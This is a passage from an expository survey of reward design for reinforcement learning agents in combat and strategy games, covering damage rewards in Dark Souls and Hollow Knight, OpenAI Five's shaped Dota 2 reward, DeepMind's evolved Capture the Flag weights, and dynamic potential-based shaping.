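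Agents did learn to run away in *Dark Souls III*, a later game in the series. *Novel Reinforcement Learning Research Platform for Role-Playing Games* (Csereoka, Roman and colleagues, 2022) describes early agents that used up the stamina they needed to attack and dodge, then fled from the boss instead of resting between attacks. The researchers gave the agents unlimited stamina, but one group still mostly moved around. Its fights lasted longer, but it did little damage and won none of them.

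The first win came after Csereoka and colleagues had reduced the number of actions, trained for longer and changed the reward weights, so we can't tell which change helped. Their most successful agent won about 2% of its fights late in training. It earned 60 for a successful attack, lost 50 for taking damage, and gained or lost 2,000 for winning or dying. One death cancelled out 33 successful attacks. For two less successful agents, one death cancelled out 10 and 20, so a larger reward for attacking, relative to the penalty for dying, did not lead to better results here.

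### Too little training, or too little information

Short training runs alone could explain the failure in DSLE, even if the reward was sound. SMAC's agents trained for 10 million steps, a hundred times as many as DSLE's, and most runs still failed in the hardest battles. Gezgin and colleagues say their results show what the methods can do on a realistic training budget, not how hard the bosses would be with unlimited training.

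Learning from images may also have slowed the agents down. SoulsGym, a software package for training agents on *Dark Souls III*, gives them exact information such as the player's position and the timing of animations. Its developers report a 45% win rate against Iudex Gundyr, the same boss that Csereoka and colleagues' agents fought using screen images. The projects differ in other ways, but the gap suggests that this kind of fight is much easier to learn when the agent doesn't have to interpret images.

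The strength of the player's character also matters. SCOPE never beat the Capra Demon with the standard low-level character, but it won 96% of fights with a much stronger one. It also won 88% of fights against another early boss, the Taurus Demon. Most of the 22 bosses remained unbeaten even with this advantage.

Gezgin and colleagues used the same reward in every PPO and DQN run. To find out how much the reward contributed, researchers would have to train agents on the same boss with several damage weights.

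### Bosses that damage does not measure

Increasing the reward for damage would not help against every boss. The Bed of Chaos has a single point of health. To win, the player has to destroy two objects in the arena while the floor collapses into deadly pits. Destroying the first object removes none of the boss's health, so an agent that destroys it and then falls gets no more reward than one that falls straight away.

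Seath the Scaleless can't lose health until the player finds and breaks a crystal elsewhere in the arena. Before then, an agent earns nothing for attacking Seath or walking to the crystal. If the agent gets hit less often when it keeps its distance, the penalty for lost health also discourages it from exploring near the boss.

The bosses Ornstein and Smough fight together, and when one dies, the other heals and becomes stronger. Suppose each has 100 health and the survivor heals fully. Killing one before attacking the other takes 200 damage in total, but taking 50 health from Smough before killing Ornstein raises the total to 250, because Smough recovers the lost health. An agent rewarded for every point of damage to either boss would earn more by splitting its attacks, even though this makes the fight longer and harder.

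A designer could reward progress that doesn't lower the boss's health, such as destroying each object in the Bed of Chaos fight or breaking Seath's crystal. Potential-based shaping could do this without changing the best policy, as long as the potential is zero however the episode ends. But the designer would have to know how to beat each boss and write a different potential for it.

### A high score without a kill

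SCOPE does not use the reward formula. In each generation, it tries out 25 policies in one fight each and shifts the next generation towards those with the best scores. The score, called the fitness, depends only on the health left at the end:

$$f = 100\,(H_p + 1 - H_b)$$

$H_p$ is the fraction of health the player has left, and $H_b$ the fraction the boss has left. A perfect win scores 200. But an agent that never attacks and reaches the time limit unhurt scores 100, one point more than an agent that dies after removing 99% of the boss's health.

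A fight without a kill can score higher than a win. If time runs out when the agent has 80% of its health and the boss has 60%, the score is 120. An agent that kills the boss and has 10% of its health left scores 110. Gezgin and colleagues therefore counted wins separately.

This flaw probably mattered little in the experiments, because agents usually died long before the time limit. A dead agent has no health left, so its score is the percentage of the boss's health that it removed. SCOPE also has no fixed death penalty that could obscure small differences in damage. This may help explain why it learned to beat the Asylum Demon when PPO and DQN did not, but it also practised in more fights and had a much simpler policy, with only 1,514 numbers to adjust.

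### Half a win's reward for damage in Hollow Knight

*Adapting Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Boss Fights in Hollow Knight* (Lee, 2023) gave damage far more weight and tested several reward schemes on the same boss. *Hollow Knight* is a two-dimensional action game, and the boss, Marmu, has only one type of attack. A win added 1,000 to the agent's reward, removing the boss's full health added 500, and each hit the agent took subtracted 50. Some agents also received 1 each time they used an action that could hurt the boss, whether or not it landed.

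Lee trained seven agents for 1,000 fights each. The table shows how many of its first 300 and last 300 fights each agent won. "Health" means the reward for damage dealt together with the penalty for hits taken.

| Rewards | Wins in first 300 fights | Wins in last 300 fights |
|---|---|---|
| Winning | 22 | 177 |
| Health | 115 | 115 |
| Winning and health | 162 | 205 |
| Attacking actions | 0 | 0 |
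| Winning and attacking actions | 0 | 0 |
| Health and attacking actions | 120 | 98 |
| All three | 215 | 201 |

Adding health rewards to the win reward raised the number of wins from 22 to 162 at the start, but the difference was much smaller by the end. With health rewards alone, the agent won fights early on but did not improve. Without the win bonus, an exchange increased its reward only if the agent removed more than a tenth of the boss's health for each hit it took, so it had less reason to take the risks needed to finish a fight.

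Rewarding attacking actions without rewarding damage failed completely. According to Lee, the agent with only this reward tried to stay alive as long as possible and use as many rewarded actions as it could. Adding a reward of 1,000 for a win made no difference, because the agent never won. The agent rewarded only for winning had no other reward to pursue, and it got its first win by luck in its 22nd fight.

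Lee trained each agent only once, so luck makes these comparisons uncertain. In an earlier run, an agent with only the win reward first won in its 511th fight. Lee also found an error in the learning formula, which discounted the value of a situation ten steps ahead as if it were one step ahead.

The incentive to avoid fighting was, if anything, stronger than in DSLE, because staying away from Marmu carried no penalty. Suppose an agent takes four hits in a typical win, and in a typical defeat takes all nine and removes half of the boss's health. Without discounting, a win returns 1,300 and a defeat −200, so fighting is better than staying away only if the agent wins more than 13% of its fights. The agent still learned to fight, probably because each successful hit gave it an immediate, noticeable reward and Marmu was easy enough for it to land many of them.

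This advantage disappeared against the Traitor Lord, a harder boss that has four attacks and moves faster. Neither the agent with all three rewards nor the agent with only the win reward won any of its 1,000 fights. Two other agents that had first trained against Marmu won once each. A generous damage reward was therefore not enough to beat a difficult boss in so few fights.

### Credit for damage only after a defeat

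An agent can also receive credit for damage at the end of a fight instead of after each hit. Dayo, Ogbinar and Naval (2025) did this with the *Dungeons & Dragons* agent described earlier. It receives 10 for a win, 0 for a draw, and for a loss

$$-10 \times \frac{\text{enemy's remaining health}}{\text{enemy's maximum health}}$$

The penalty is therefore 10 for losing to an untouched enemy and only 1 for losing to one with 10% of its health left. The agent can't gain by letting the enemy heal and attacking it again, because only the enemy's final health counts. But the agent still has to work out which of its earlier actions caused the damage. The researchers give no figures for an agent without the scaled penalty, so it isn't clear how much the penalty sped up learning.

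This reward makes a draw better than any loss that leaves the enemy with some health. If the enemy has half its health left after the agent's average loss, a fight to the death is better than a certain draw only when the agent has more than a one-in-three chance of winning. In a tournament where every character was a fighter, the trained agents drew between 22 and 42 of their 240 fights, and their fights averaged 162 to 264 rounds. A simple script drew only four, and its fights averaged 51 rounds.

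The long fights are consistent with agents playing for a draw, but Dayo and colleagues don't say this was the cause. An agent that chose its actions at random also had long fights, averaging 100 rounds, so poor play could explain part of the difference. The agent with the longest fights had trained only against the script. The researchers found that agents trained this way learned to exploit the script's bugs, which did not prepare them well for other opponents.

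With a similar penalty in DSLE, the agent would lose much less reward for a close defeat. If the death penalty were 10 times the boss's remaining share of health, an agent that died after a minute with the boss on 1% health would get about 0.4 without discounting, instead of −9.5. That is much better than the −7.2 for staying away. Removing 7 of the Capra Demon's 771 health points would reduce the penalty by 0.09, ten times what the agent earns for that damage now. Fights against this boss usually end within 20 seconds, so the agent would get this credit soon, but the credit would still be small compared with the effect of dying a second earlier or later.

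## Dota 2: many signals with changing weights

While the *Dark Souls* agents had almost nothing to learn from between deaths, OpenAI's *Dota 2* agents had 21 signals, from a hero's health to the gold it collected. OpenAI changed the weights of these signals both within a match and over months of training.

### A reward list without damage to heroes

*Dota 2* is a strategy game in which two teams of five defend bases in opposite corners of a map. Each player controls one character, called a hero. A team wins by destroying the main building in the enemy base. Heroes grow stronger with gold and experience, which they earn by killing enemy heroes and creeps, the small computer-controlled soldiers that march towards each base. A match lasts about 45 minutes.

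*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes OpenAI Five, in which five copies of one neural network each control a hero and make about 20,000 decisions per match. It trained for ten months, mostly against itself. In April 2019 it beat the reigning world champions 2–0. It then won 99.4% of 7,257 games against the public, though people abandoned more than two fifths of the games it won. It supported only 17 of the game's 117 heroes.

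The team set the weights by hand at the start of the project and later made only small changes. These are the main ones:

| Signal | Weight | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Winning the match | 5 | Every hero on the team |
| Change in health, as a share of full health | 2 | The hero |
| Dying | −1 | The hero |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 | The hero |
| Killing a creep | −0.16 | The hero |
| Each unit of gold gained | 0.006 | The hero |
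| Each point of experience gained | 0.002 | The hero |
| Destroying a tower | 2.25 to 4.5 | Every hero on the team |

The weight on killing a hero is negative because a kill also brings a lot of gold and experience, and Berner and colleagues wanted to reduce the total reward. Suppose a kill brings 300 gold and 400 experience. The gold adds 1.8 to the reward and the experience adds 0.8, so the kill is still worth 2 after the 0.6 penalty. The weight on killing creeps is negative for the same reason, and the total reward is about 0.4 per creep.

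Heroes earn two thirds of the reward for a tower gradually, as it loses health, and the rest when it falls. No signal directly rewards damage to an enemy hero. The health signal covers only the hero's own health, and it doesn't count every point equally. A hero with a fraction $x$ of its full health has a health score of

$$\frac{x + 1 - (1 - x)^4}{2}$$

The health score runs from 0 for a dead hero to 1 for a hero at full health, and it falls faster as the hero gets closer to death. Dropping from full health to 90% lowers the score by 0.05 and the reward by 0.10. Dropping from 10% to zero lowers the score by 0.22 and the reward by 0.44, in addition to the penalty for dying. The damage rewards in *Street Fighter* penalize both losses equally. Berner and colleagues never tuned the Dota 2 formula, so they don't show whether the curve helped.

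### Turning the enemy's losses into gains

The agents earn reward for hurting enemies because OpenAI subtracts the average reward of the five enemy heroes from each hero's own reward. If an enemy falls from full health to half, its health score drops from 1 to about 0.72, so it loses 0.56 in reward. This lowers the average enemy reward by about 0.11, so each of the agents' five heroes gains about 0.11, for a total of 0.56.

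The rewards of all ten heroes therefore add up to zero, so two copies of the agent can't both gain from a brawl, unlike in *Street Fighter II*. The subtraction also applies to signals that would otherwise reward only one side. When a tower falls, the defenders lose as much as the attackers gain, so they have a reason to protect it.

If the injured enemy heals fully, its health score returns to 1 and it gains a reward of 0.56. Each of the agent's heroes then loses 0.11, which cancels the earlier gain. A reward that counted only damage dealt would ignore the healing. In *StarCraft II*, this let agents collect extra reward by damaging shields again after they regenerated.

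Because of discounting, later healing cancels only part of the gain, as in the duel calculated by hand. Berner and colleagues describe the discount factor by its horizon, the delay after which a reward keeps about 37% of its weight. With a horizon of 180 seconds, healing a minute later cancels about 72% of the gain. With the 840-second horizon used late in training, it cancels 93%.

### Smaller rewards as the match goes on

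A hero that struggles to kill one creep early in a match can often kill several with a single stroke by the end. Late play therefore produces far more reward, and training would concentrate on it at the expense of the opening. To balance the two, OpenAI multiplies every reward except the one for winning or losing by

$$0.6^{T/10}$$

where $T$ is the number of minutes since the match began. A tower with a weight of 2.25 earns each hero 1.35 after ten minutes and 0.49 after thirty. The reward for winning stays at 5, so a win is worth about two of these towers at the start and ten at the half-hour mark.

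This factor depends on the match clock, whereas discounting depends on how far ahead a reward lies. The agent can observe the clock, so the network can learn that a tower is worth less later in the match.

### From each hero's reward to the team's

When one hero kills an enemy, OpenAI has to decide how much of the reward its teammates should share. The number $\tau$, which Berner and colleagues call team spirit, sets that proportion. If a hero's own reward is $\rho_i$ and the team's average is $\bar\rho$, the hero receives

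$$r_i = (1 - \tau)\,\rho_i + \tau\,\bar\rho$$

Suppose a hero earns 2 for a kill and its four teammates earn nothing, so the team average is 0.4. The table shows how the five heroes share the reward.

| Team spirit | Reward for the killer | Reward for each teammate | Weight on damage dealt relative to damage taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 0.00 | 0.20 |
| 0.3 | 1.52 | 0.12 | 0.26 |
| 0.8 | 0.72 | 0.32 | 0.56 |
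| 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 1.00 |

The last column follows from subtracting enemy rewards. A hero receives a fifth of the reward for an enemy's lost health, regardless of team spirit or which hero dealt the damage. Its penalty for losing its own health falls from the full amount at a team spirit of 0 to a fifth at a team spirit of 1. Raising team spirit therefore reduces the fighting hero's net penalty for an even exchange of damage, much like raising $\lambda$ in *Street Fighter*.

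This ratio covers only the health signal and didn't determine how the agents played. Early in training, when a low team spirit should have made heroes protective of their own health, OpenAI Five preferred large group fights to collecting resources. Gold and experience from kills may have outweighed the lost health.

OpenAI raised team spirit from 0.3 to 1 during training. At a low value, each hero can more easily learn which of its own actions earned reward, while a high value better matches the real aim of team success. In short test runs, 0 worked best at the very start and 0.5 at a somewhat higher level of skill. Berner and colleagues expected 1 to be best later on, but these runs ended too early to test that.

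### Training on wins alone

Berner and colleagues also trained an agent that was rewarded only for the result of the match. They measured skill with the TrueSkill rating system. On their scale, random play scores 0, and a gap of 8.3 points means the stronger agent wins about 80% of the time. The agent reached 155, far above the score of about 100 for a hand-written program that could beat beginners. The version of OpenAI Five that beat the world champions scored 254, but it had far more training.

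According to Berner and colleagues, the agent needed much more practice than a matching agent trained with the full reward. It played the opening less well but learned to coordinate fights late in the match. This fits the timing of its only reward, which came when the match ended.

The agent also had a longer horizon, one hour instead of 180 seconds. At the start of a 45-minute match, a win keeps about 47% of its weight with the one-hour horizon and less than a millionth with the 180-second one. An agent with only the win reward could hardly have learned its opening moves with a 180-second horizon. Because both the reward and the horizon changed, the comparison doesn't show the effect of the reward alone.

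The agent still did far better than the early *StarCraft II* agents with an outcome-only reward, which never learned to win. Self-play probably helped. The extra signals were useful in *Dota 2*, but the agent could learn to play at a basic level without them.

It is hard to tell whether the agents with the full reward were planning for a win or for the other signals. In a post about an earlier version, OpenAI observed that the agents gave up gold to group together and attack towers, and took this as evidence of long-term planning. But destroying even one of the least valuable towers earns each hero a reward of 2.25, the same as gaining 375 gold, so the agents would have had a reason to attack towers even if they had ignored the result of the match.

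### Two kinds of changing weight

OpenAI Five's reward changes in two ways. The time weight follows a fixed rule based on the game clock, which the agent can see. Team spirit changes the rule itself, so the same kill at the same minute earns a different reward in a later month of training. In a 2026 survey comparing twelve families of methods for changing rewards, Bahrpeyma calls the first case state-dependent variation and the second parametric revision.

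One of the families is schedule-based shaping, in which weights follow a timetable. Examples include raising team spirit and gradually removing a dense reward until only the reward for winning remains.

### Fading out the dense reward

Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017) tested such a fade in *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, using simulated bodies in four contests. In one contest, sumo, an agent wins by knocking its opponent over or pushing it out of a ring. The winner receives 1,000 and the loser −1,000; after a draw, both receive −1,000. But an untrained agent with a two-legged body can't stand, so it almost never wins by acting at random.

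The researchers therefore added a dense reward for basic skills. In humanoid sumo, the agent gains 5 at each step if its body is upright and loses 5 if it isn't. It also loses reward for distance from the centre of the ring, for effort and for hard impacts. If $s_t$ is this dense reward and $R$ is the reward for the result, the agent receives

$$r_t = \alpha\, s_t + (1 - \alpha)\, R$$

with $R$ counting only at the last step. During training, $\alpha$ falls steadily to zero. When it is 0.5, a step upright in the centre earns about 2.5 and a win earns 500. When it is 0.1, they earn about 0.5 and 900. The fade took 500 rounds of training in sumo, and the dense reward was typically present for only 10–15% of training.

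For comparison, Bansal and colleagues trained other agents on the full dense reward plus the full reward for the result, with no fade. The sumo agents learned to stand up and move to the centre, but not to fight. In a penalty shoot-out, the goalkeeper learned to stand but not to defend, and the kicker carried the ball towards the goal instead of kicking it. Agents trained with the fade clearly beat those trained without it in both games.

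A rough calculation shows why standing still could look attractive. With the researchers' discount factor of 0.995, earning 5 per step forever is worth 1,000, as much as a win. The table assumes that a match ends in a draw after 500 steps and that a fight takes 100 steps to decide. It leaves out the smaller penalties for movement and distance, which would make fighting even less attractive.

| Reward | Stand until the draw | Fight and win | Fight and lose | Chance of winning needed to prefer fighting |
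|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense reward and result, no fade | 837 | 1,000 | −212 | 87% |
| Result only | −82 | 606 | −606 | 43% |

Two equally skilled fighters each win about half of their fights. They have a good reason to attack each other only after the dense reward has faded out.

The dense reward also has to last until the agent can win, or the agent will have nothing left to learn from. Self-play reduces this danger because the opponent is close to the agent's own level, but a *Dark Souls* boss is equally strong whatever the agent's skill.

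Designers can also switch rewards in stages. *HARL-A* (2025) trains simulated robots for sumo by rewarding them first for walking to a goal and then for pushing a block out of the ring. They face opponents only in the last stage, which rewards them for forcing an opponent out and penalizes them for leaving the ring.

### Potentials that change during training

A fade changes what the agent is trying to maximise, so the best policy can be different at the start and at the end. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, proved that a designer can avoid this with a changing potential. The agent has to receive

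$$F = \gamma\,\Phi(s', t') - \Phi(s, t)$$

where $t$ is the time at which it arrived in the state it is leaving, and $t'$ the time at which it arrives in the new one.

Suppose there is no discounting and an agent moves through three states with potentials 0, 10 and 25. It receives 10 and then 15, for a total of 25. If the designer raises the middle state's potential to 20 while the agent is there, the rule still subtracts the 10 that applied when the agent arrived, so the total stays at 25. If the designer subtracted 20 instead, the total would be 15. The agent would then lose 10 by passing through that state and nothing by going around it, so the best route could change.

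With the correct rule, potentials cancel as fixed ones do, however often the designer changes them. Devlin and Kudenko tested this in a maze where the shortest route took 41 steps. Some agents received a new random potential at every step, and others received potentials that tended to lead them away from the goal. Both groups took longer to learn than agents without shaping, but all found the 41-step route. Earlier work had assumed that the potentials must converge before an agent could, but in this test they never did.

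The guarantee is weaker when several agents learn together, because shaping leaves the Nash equilibria unchanged but can affect which one the agents reach. In a second test, two agents could take a safe reward of 5 or try to coordinate, earning 10 if their choices matched and losing 10 if they didn't. Without shaping, they learned to coordinate less than 10% of the time. With random potentials, they did so more often and never settled on the losing outcome. Even a potential that preserves the equilibria could therefore change the style that two fighters develop in self-play.

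Unlike a fixed potential, a changing one also isn't equivalent to a set of starting Q-values, because those values can't include later changes. This makes a changing potential useful when the designer's knowledge improves during training. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) relies on the theorem to keep improving a potential throughout training without biasing the agent towards a worse policy.

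Berner and colleagues modelled OpenAI Five's reward loosely on potential-based shaping but note that the guarantees don't apply. One reason is that heroes earn reward for gaining gold but don't lose that reward when they spend the gold or lose it by dying. Another is the time weight, which shrinks rewards as the game goes on. If an enemy loses health at minute 10 and regains it at minute 20, the agents gain 0.6 times the usual reward and lose only 0.36 times that reward, so they keep 0.24 times the usual reward even without discounting. To remove this gain, OpenAI would have to apply the time weight to the potential itself. The potential from the enemy's lost health would then shrink over time, and the agents would lose the 0.24 gradually before the enemy healed.

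### Outdated estimates and old habits

Agents such as OpenAI Five learn by comparing the reward they get with the reward they predicted. When the weights change, those predictions are out of date. If OpenAI suddenly raised team spirit from 0.3 to 0.8, the kill that had earned the hero 1.52 would earn 0.72, which is 0.80 less than predicted. Training would then discourage a good attack until the predictions adjusted.

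Berner and colleagues reduced this problem by spreading each change over one or two days, or several thousand rounds of training. OpenAI Five also used each piece of experience only about once, soon after collecting it. Algorithms such as DQN instead store old experience and learn from it repeatedly, so when the weights change, the stored rewards are wrong unless the designer has kept the original signals and recalculates them. Bahrpeyma finds that existing theory gives little direct guidance on how changing rewards interact with learned value estimates and stored experience.

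Letting the agent observe the current weights can also keep its estimates accurate, because it can learn a separate estimate for each setting. Berner and colleagues tried drawing team spirit at random for each match and giving it to the network as an input. They soon decided this wasn't helping and fixed the input to a single setting, which left 128 unneeded numbers in the network.

Months later, a team member found that replacing those numbers with zeros made the agent win about 55% of its games against the unaltered version. The shaped reward stayed about the same, which the researchers believe is why training never produced the improvement.

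The order of changes can also matter. OpenAI added an item called Divine Rapier to the original training run only after team spirit had reached 1. A hero that dies drops the Rapier, and an enemy can pick it up. A later run included the item from the start, with a lower team spirit. Its agents got worse once they began using the Rapier, but kept improving when the researchers banned it. Berner and colleagues suspect that the Rapier made rewards vary too much for the network to learn reliable estimates.

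Agents can also keep habits after the reasons for them are gone. Early agents lost every fight with Roshan, a powerful neutral monster, and learned to avoid it. They kept avoiding it even when they were strong enough to win, so the researchers gave Roshan a random amount of health in each training match, which let even weak agents kill it sometimes. At one stage, agents also moved as a group of five in a single lane, one of the three paths between the bases. They earned quick rewards from fights but gave up the resources in the other lanes. OpenAI added a penalty for leaving an assigned lane, though a later test suggested that it hadn't been needed.

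The final version of OpenAI Five still had many features of its early style. A second agent, trained from scratch for two months in the final version of the game, used about a fifth of the computing power and beat the original in more than 98% of games. The original agent probably kept some habits that held it back, but its game version, observations and network had all changed during training, so the rewards may not be the cause. The second agent's team spirit also rose during training, from 0.3 to 0.8, which shows that an agent can become very strong while its reward changes.

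## Quake III and after: weights chosen by an algorithm

OpenAI set the reward weights for its *Dota 2* agents by hand, while the AI company DeepMind had an algorithm adjust the weights for its agents in the first-person shooter *Quake III Arena*. Each DeepMind agent learned using its own weights for events such as tagging an opponent, and the algorithm copied the weights of agents that won more matches to other agents.

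### Thirteen events, but no reward for winning

In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) trained agents to play Capture the Flag. Two teams of two play for five minutes on a randomly generated map. To score, a player takes the flag from the enemy base and carries it home while their own team's flag is safe there. Players can tag an opponent with a disc-firing weapon, which makes the opponent drop the flag and restart from their own base after a delay. The agents see only the screen image and choose an action 15 times a second.

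The reward depends on thirteen events, which include tags but not points of damage, so a tag is the equivalent of a kill in *Doom*. The table compares the game's default points with the signs of the weights that DeepMind's algorithm adjusted.

| Event | Default points | Sign of the adjustable weight |
|---|---|---|
| The agent captures a flag | 6 | + |
| A teammate captures a flag | 5 | + |
| The agent tags an opponent carrying a flag | 2 | + |
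| The agent tags any other opponent | 1 | + |
| The agent picks up or returns a flag | 1 | + |
| A teammate picks up or returns a flag | 0 | + |
| An opponent tags the agent, with or without a flag | 0 | − |
| The opponents capture, pick up or return a flag | 0 | − |

Winning the match is not one of the thirteen events. The agents learn to win because the algorithm favours weights that lead to wins.

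### Learning, comparing, copying and mutating

DeepMind trained 30 agents at once and gave each one random starting weights between 0.1 and 10. The agents played with and against others of similar skill, and each adjusted its policy to earn more reward under its own weights.

The algorithm rates every agent on its match results. From time to time, it compares two agents by using their ratings to estimate how often two copies of one would beat two copies of the other. Suppose agent A is rated 1,000 and agent B is rated 1,100. On the scale that Jaderberg and colleagues used, two Bs would beat two As about 76% of the time. That is above their 70% threshold for copying, so A replaces its network and its reward weights with B's.

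The algorithm then mutates the copy. Each weight has a 5% chance of rising or falling by 20%, so if B's weight on tagging is 2, A's might become 2.4. There are thirteen weights, so in about half of all copies none of them changes. A then plays at least 1,000 games before the algorithm can change it again. Other agents will eventually copy the new weight if it helps A win, and A will copy a better agent if it makes A lose. The algorithm handles settings such as the learning rate in much the same way.

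The weights changed considerably over 450,000 games. The weight on picking up the enemy flag started large and later fell, while the reward for tagging opponents and the penalty for enemy captures doubled. Towards the end of training, the agents also defended their own base more often. Match results determined the changes in the weights, whereas OpenAI Five's team spirit changed on a schedule.

### Evolved weights against the game's own points

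Jaderberg and colleagues also trained agents on the game's default points, through self-play and without evolving any weights. These agents improved but levelled off below strong human players, while the full DeepMind agents became much better than those players.

The full agents also trained against a population of opponents and had a more elaborate network, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the weights. A better comparison is between two populations with the same simpler network, one trained on the default points and the other on evolved weights. In a test without opponents, pairs of agents from the first population captured an average of 14 flags per match, pairs from the second captured 23, and pairs of full agents captured 37. This test measures navigation and teamwork but not fighting.

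The default points are also a weak example of hand-set shaping. The game's designers chose them for a scoreboard, not for training, and included no penalties. The evolved weights may have done better partly because they covered more events. A fairer test would compare them with weights that an experienced designer had tuned for training.

Agents rewarded only for the match result learned nothing. The discount factor may explain much of this. With a discount factor of 0.99 and 15 steps a second, a reward's weight halves with every 4.6 seconds of delay, so a win one minute away has only about 0.01% of its full weight. OpenAI's *Dota 2* agent did learn from wins alone, but with a horizon of one hour.

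Forty people with experience of first-person games then played in a tournament with the agents. Teams of two agents captured an average of 16 more flags per game than teams of two people. Two professional game testers later practised for twelve hours and still won only 25% of their games and drew 6%. But on one map that stayed the same, they could beat the agents consistently after six hours by working out the agents' usual routes and avoiding them.

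The agents reacted faster than people and hit with 80% of their shots, compared with 48% for people. When the researchers lowered the agents' accuracy to the human level, the agents still beat the game's built-in opponents more often than people did.

### Two levels of optimisation

DeepMind's method solves one optimisation problem inside another. If $e_t$ is the event at step $t$ and $w(e_t)$ its weight, the problem is

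$$\max_{w}\; P(\text{win} \mid \pi_w) \quad \text{where} \quad \pi_w = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, w(e_t)\Big]$$

At the inner level, the agent looks for the policy $\pi_w$ that earns the most shaped reward under the weights $w$. At the outer level, the algorithm looks for the weights whose policy wins most often.

An outer level could correct the fault in the *Street Fighter* example, where a large weight on damage dealt favoured policy Q, which won 50% of its rounds, over policy P, which won 60%. It would select weights that led the agent to P, but it would need many results to find them. By the rule of thumb used earlier for the well-timed dodge, telling 60% from 50% takes about 200 rounds with each set of weights, and an agent must first be trained on each set.

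DeepMind's 30 agents each trained for two billion steps, or more than four years of game time. The company ran 1,920 matches at once to make this practical. The search for weights doesn't account for all of this computation, because the agents also served as one another's opponents and teammates.

Comparing agents so often also has a drawback. Jaderberg and colleagues describe their outer level as greedy, meaning it favours changes that help soon. A set of weights that would help only after 50,000 games may disappear long before then. Comparing agents less often would give such weights more time but also slow the search.

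### Turning a harmful reward around

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Utilize Shaping Rewards*, adjust the weights while training a single agent. If $r$ is the true reward and $f$ a shaping reward from the designer, the agent receives

$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) + z(s,a)\,f(s,a)$$

The weight $z$ can differ between states and actions, and it can be negative. After the agent updates its policy, the algorithm estimates how small changes to the weights would have affected that update. It then moves the weights in the direction that should raise the true reward.

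Hu and colleagues tested this on a task where an agent balances a pole on a moving cart for up to 200 steps. The true reward is −1 if the pole falls. They added a deliberately harmful shaping reward, which subtracted 0.1 whenever the agent made the pole lean less. Agents that added this reward to the true one never learned to balance well. In one form of the task, two versions of the new method kept the pole up for about 180 steps, close to what an agent without the harmful reward achieved, and a third reached 130. The learned weights had become negative. A weight of −1, for example, turns the penalty of 0.1 into a reward of 0.1 for the right action.

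A reward that is wrong everywhere is easy to fix by reversing its sign. In this test, a method with one weight for all situations learned faster than methods with many weights. The single-weight method lost that advantage when Hu and colleagues made the shaping reward helpful if the pole leaned right and harmful if it leaned left.

Damage rewards are often mixed in this way. In the duel calculated by hand, an algorithm that adjusts weights by situation could in principle keep the reward for damaging the enemy's health and remove the one for damaging its shield, which encouraged farming. Hu and colleagues didn't test their method on a combat game, so we don't know how well this would work.

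### When the outer measure is wrong

The outer level can correct the shaped reward only if its own measure is sound. Du, Han and colleagues (2019), in *LIIR*, trained teams of agents in *StarCraft II* battles. Their method gives each agent a learned reward on top of the team's, and adjusts these individual rewards to raise the team's total reward. Du and colleagues report that this worked well compared with other leading methods, but *Influence-Based Reinforcement Learning for Intrinsically-Motivated Agents* (2021) reported better results than LIIR on four SMAC battles.

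If Du and colleagues kept SMAC's default team reward, their outer level was also partly a damage reward, so it could reward an agent for holding its fire while a shield recovers. The individual rewards would then make farming easier to learn. Du and colleagues don't report this happening, but nothing in the two-level structure would prevent it.

Using the win rate as the outer measure avoids this problem but leaves others. In the duel, an outer level based only on wins would not favor an agent that killed immediately over one that farmed first, unless the delay made it lose matches.

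The win rate also depends on the opponents. DeepMind's algorithm selected agents for beating one another on maps that kept changing. Being predictable on a single map hardly hurt their results in training, which may be why the two testers could exploit it.

An algorithm can choose only among the rewards that its designer made possible. For example, no weight on damage would reward a *Dark Souls* agent for destroying the first object in the Bed of Chaos fight. *reward function design a starter pack*, an essay about rewards for advanced AI, argues more generally that a sophisticated way of choosing between reward functions doesn't help if all of them are bad.

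### How experts choose rewards

Most designers still choose rewards by trial and error. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 experts for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, and 92% had designed their latest reward this way. The researchers then watched 30 people with training or research experience in reinforcement learning, most of them PhD students, design a reward for a simple task.

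In this task, an agent moves around a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. Its goal is to avoid being hungry for as many of its 200 steps as possible, but it can eat only when it isn't thirsty. Each expert had an hour to choose a learning algorithm, its settings and four reward values, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. Rewarding the agent only for not being hungry would have been enough, but 97% of the experts added shaping.

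The final rewards of 16 experts, or 53%, failed to describe the task correctly for every position of the food and water. Most experts had ranked the four situations from worst to best and assigned rewards in the same order. One of them gave 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, because this seemed better than being both hungry and thirsty. Under that reward, the best policy was to keep drinking water and never look for food. The expert had judged each situation separately, but the agent maximises the sum of rewards over all steps. A designer can make the same mistake by setting the reward for a hit based only on how good one hit is.

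Booth and colleagues also tested whether the rewards suited other algorithms. They used three standard algorithms to retrain agents on the rewards of the 22 experts who had tried several and whose final choice worked at least in the easiest layouts. For 15 of the 22 (68%), a rejected reward did clearly better than the final choice with at least one of these algorithms. One expert's rejected reward kept the agent fed for an average of 28 steps per episode during training, compared with about 0.2 for the final choice.

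A final choice could fail the test with one algorithm and pass with the other two, so the figure of 68% doesn't mean that these rewards worked with only one algorithm. The test also counted a difference of four steps per episode as clear. Still, a larger experiment without human designers also suggested that how well a reward works depends on the training setup. Booth and colleagues ranked 5,196 rewards by how well agents performed with them, once with a discount factor of 0.99 and once with 0.8, and the two rankings were almost unrelated (correlation 0.07). Likewise, a designer who tunes the duel's win bonus by trial and error and later raises the discount factor may bring the farming back.

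### Too much shaping in game characters

Microsoft Research's *Designer-centered reinforcement learning* describes an agent that was rewarded for reaching a goal quickly and scraped along the walls, which looks unnatural in a game. The researchers added a penalty for being close to a wall. When they gave the penalty too much weight, the agent took an exaggerated detour, and in one case it ignored the goal and went to the point farthest from the walls.

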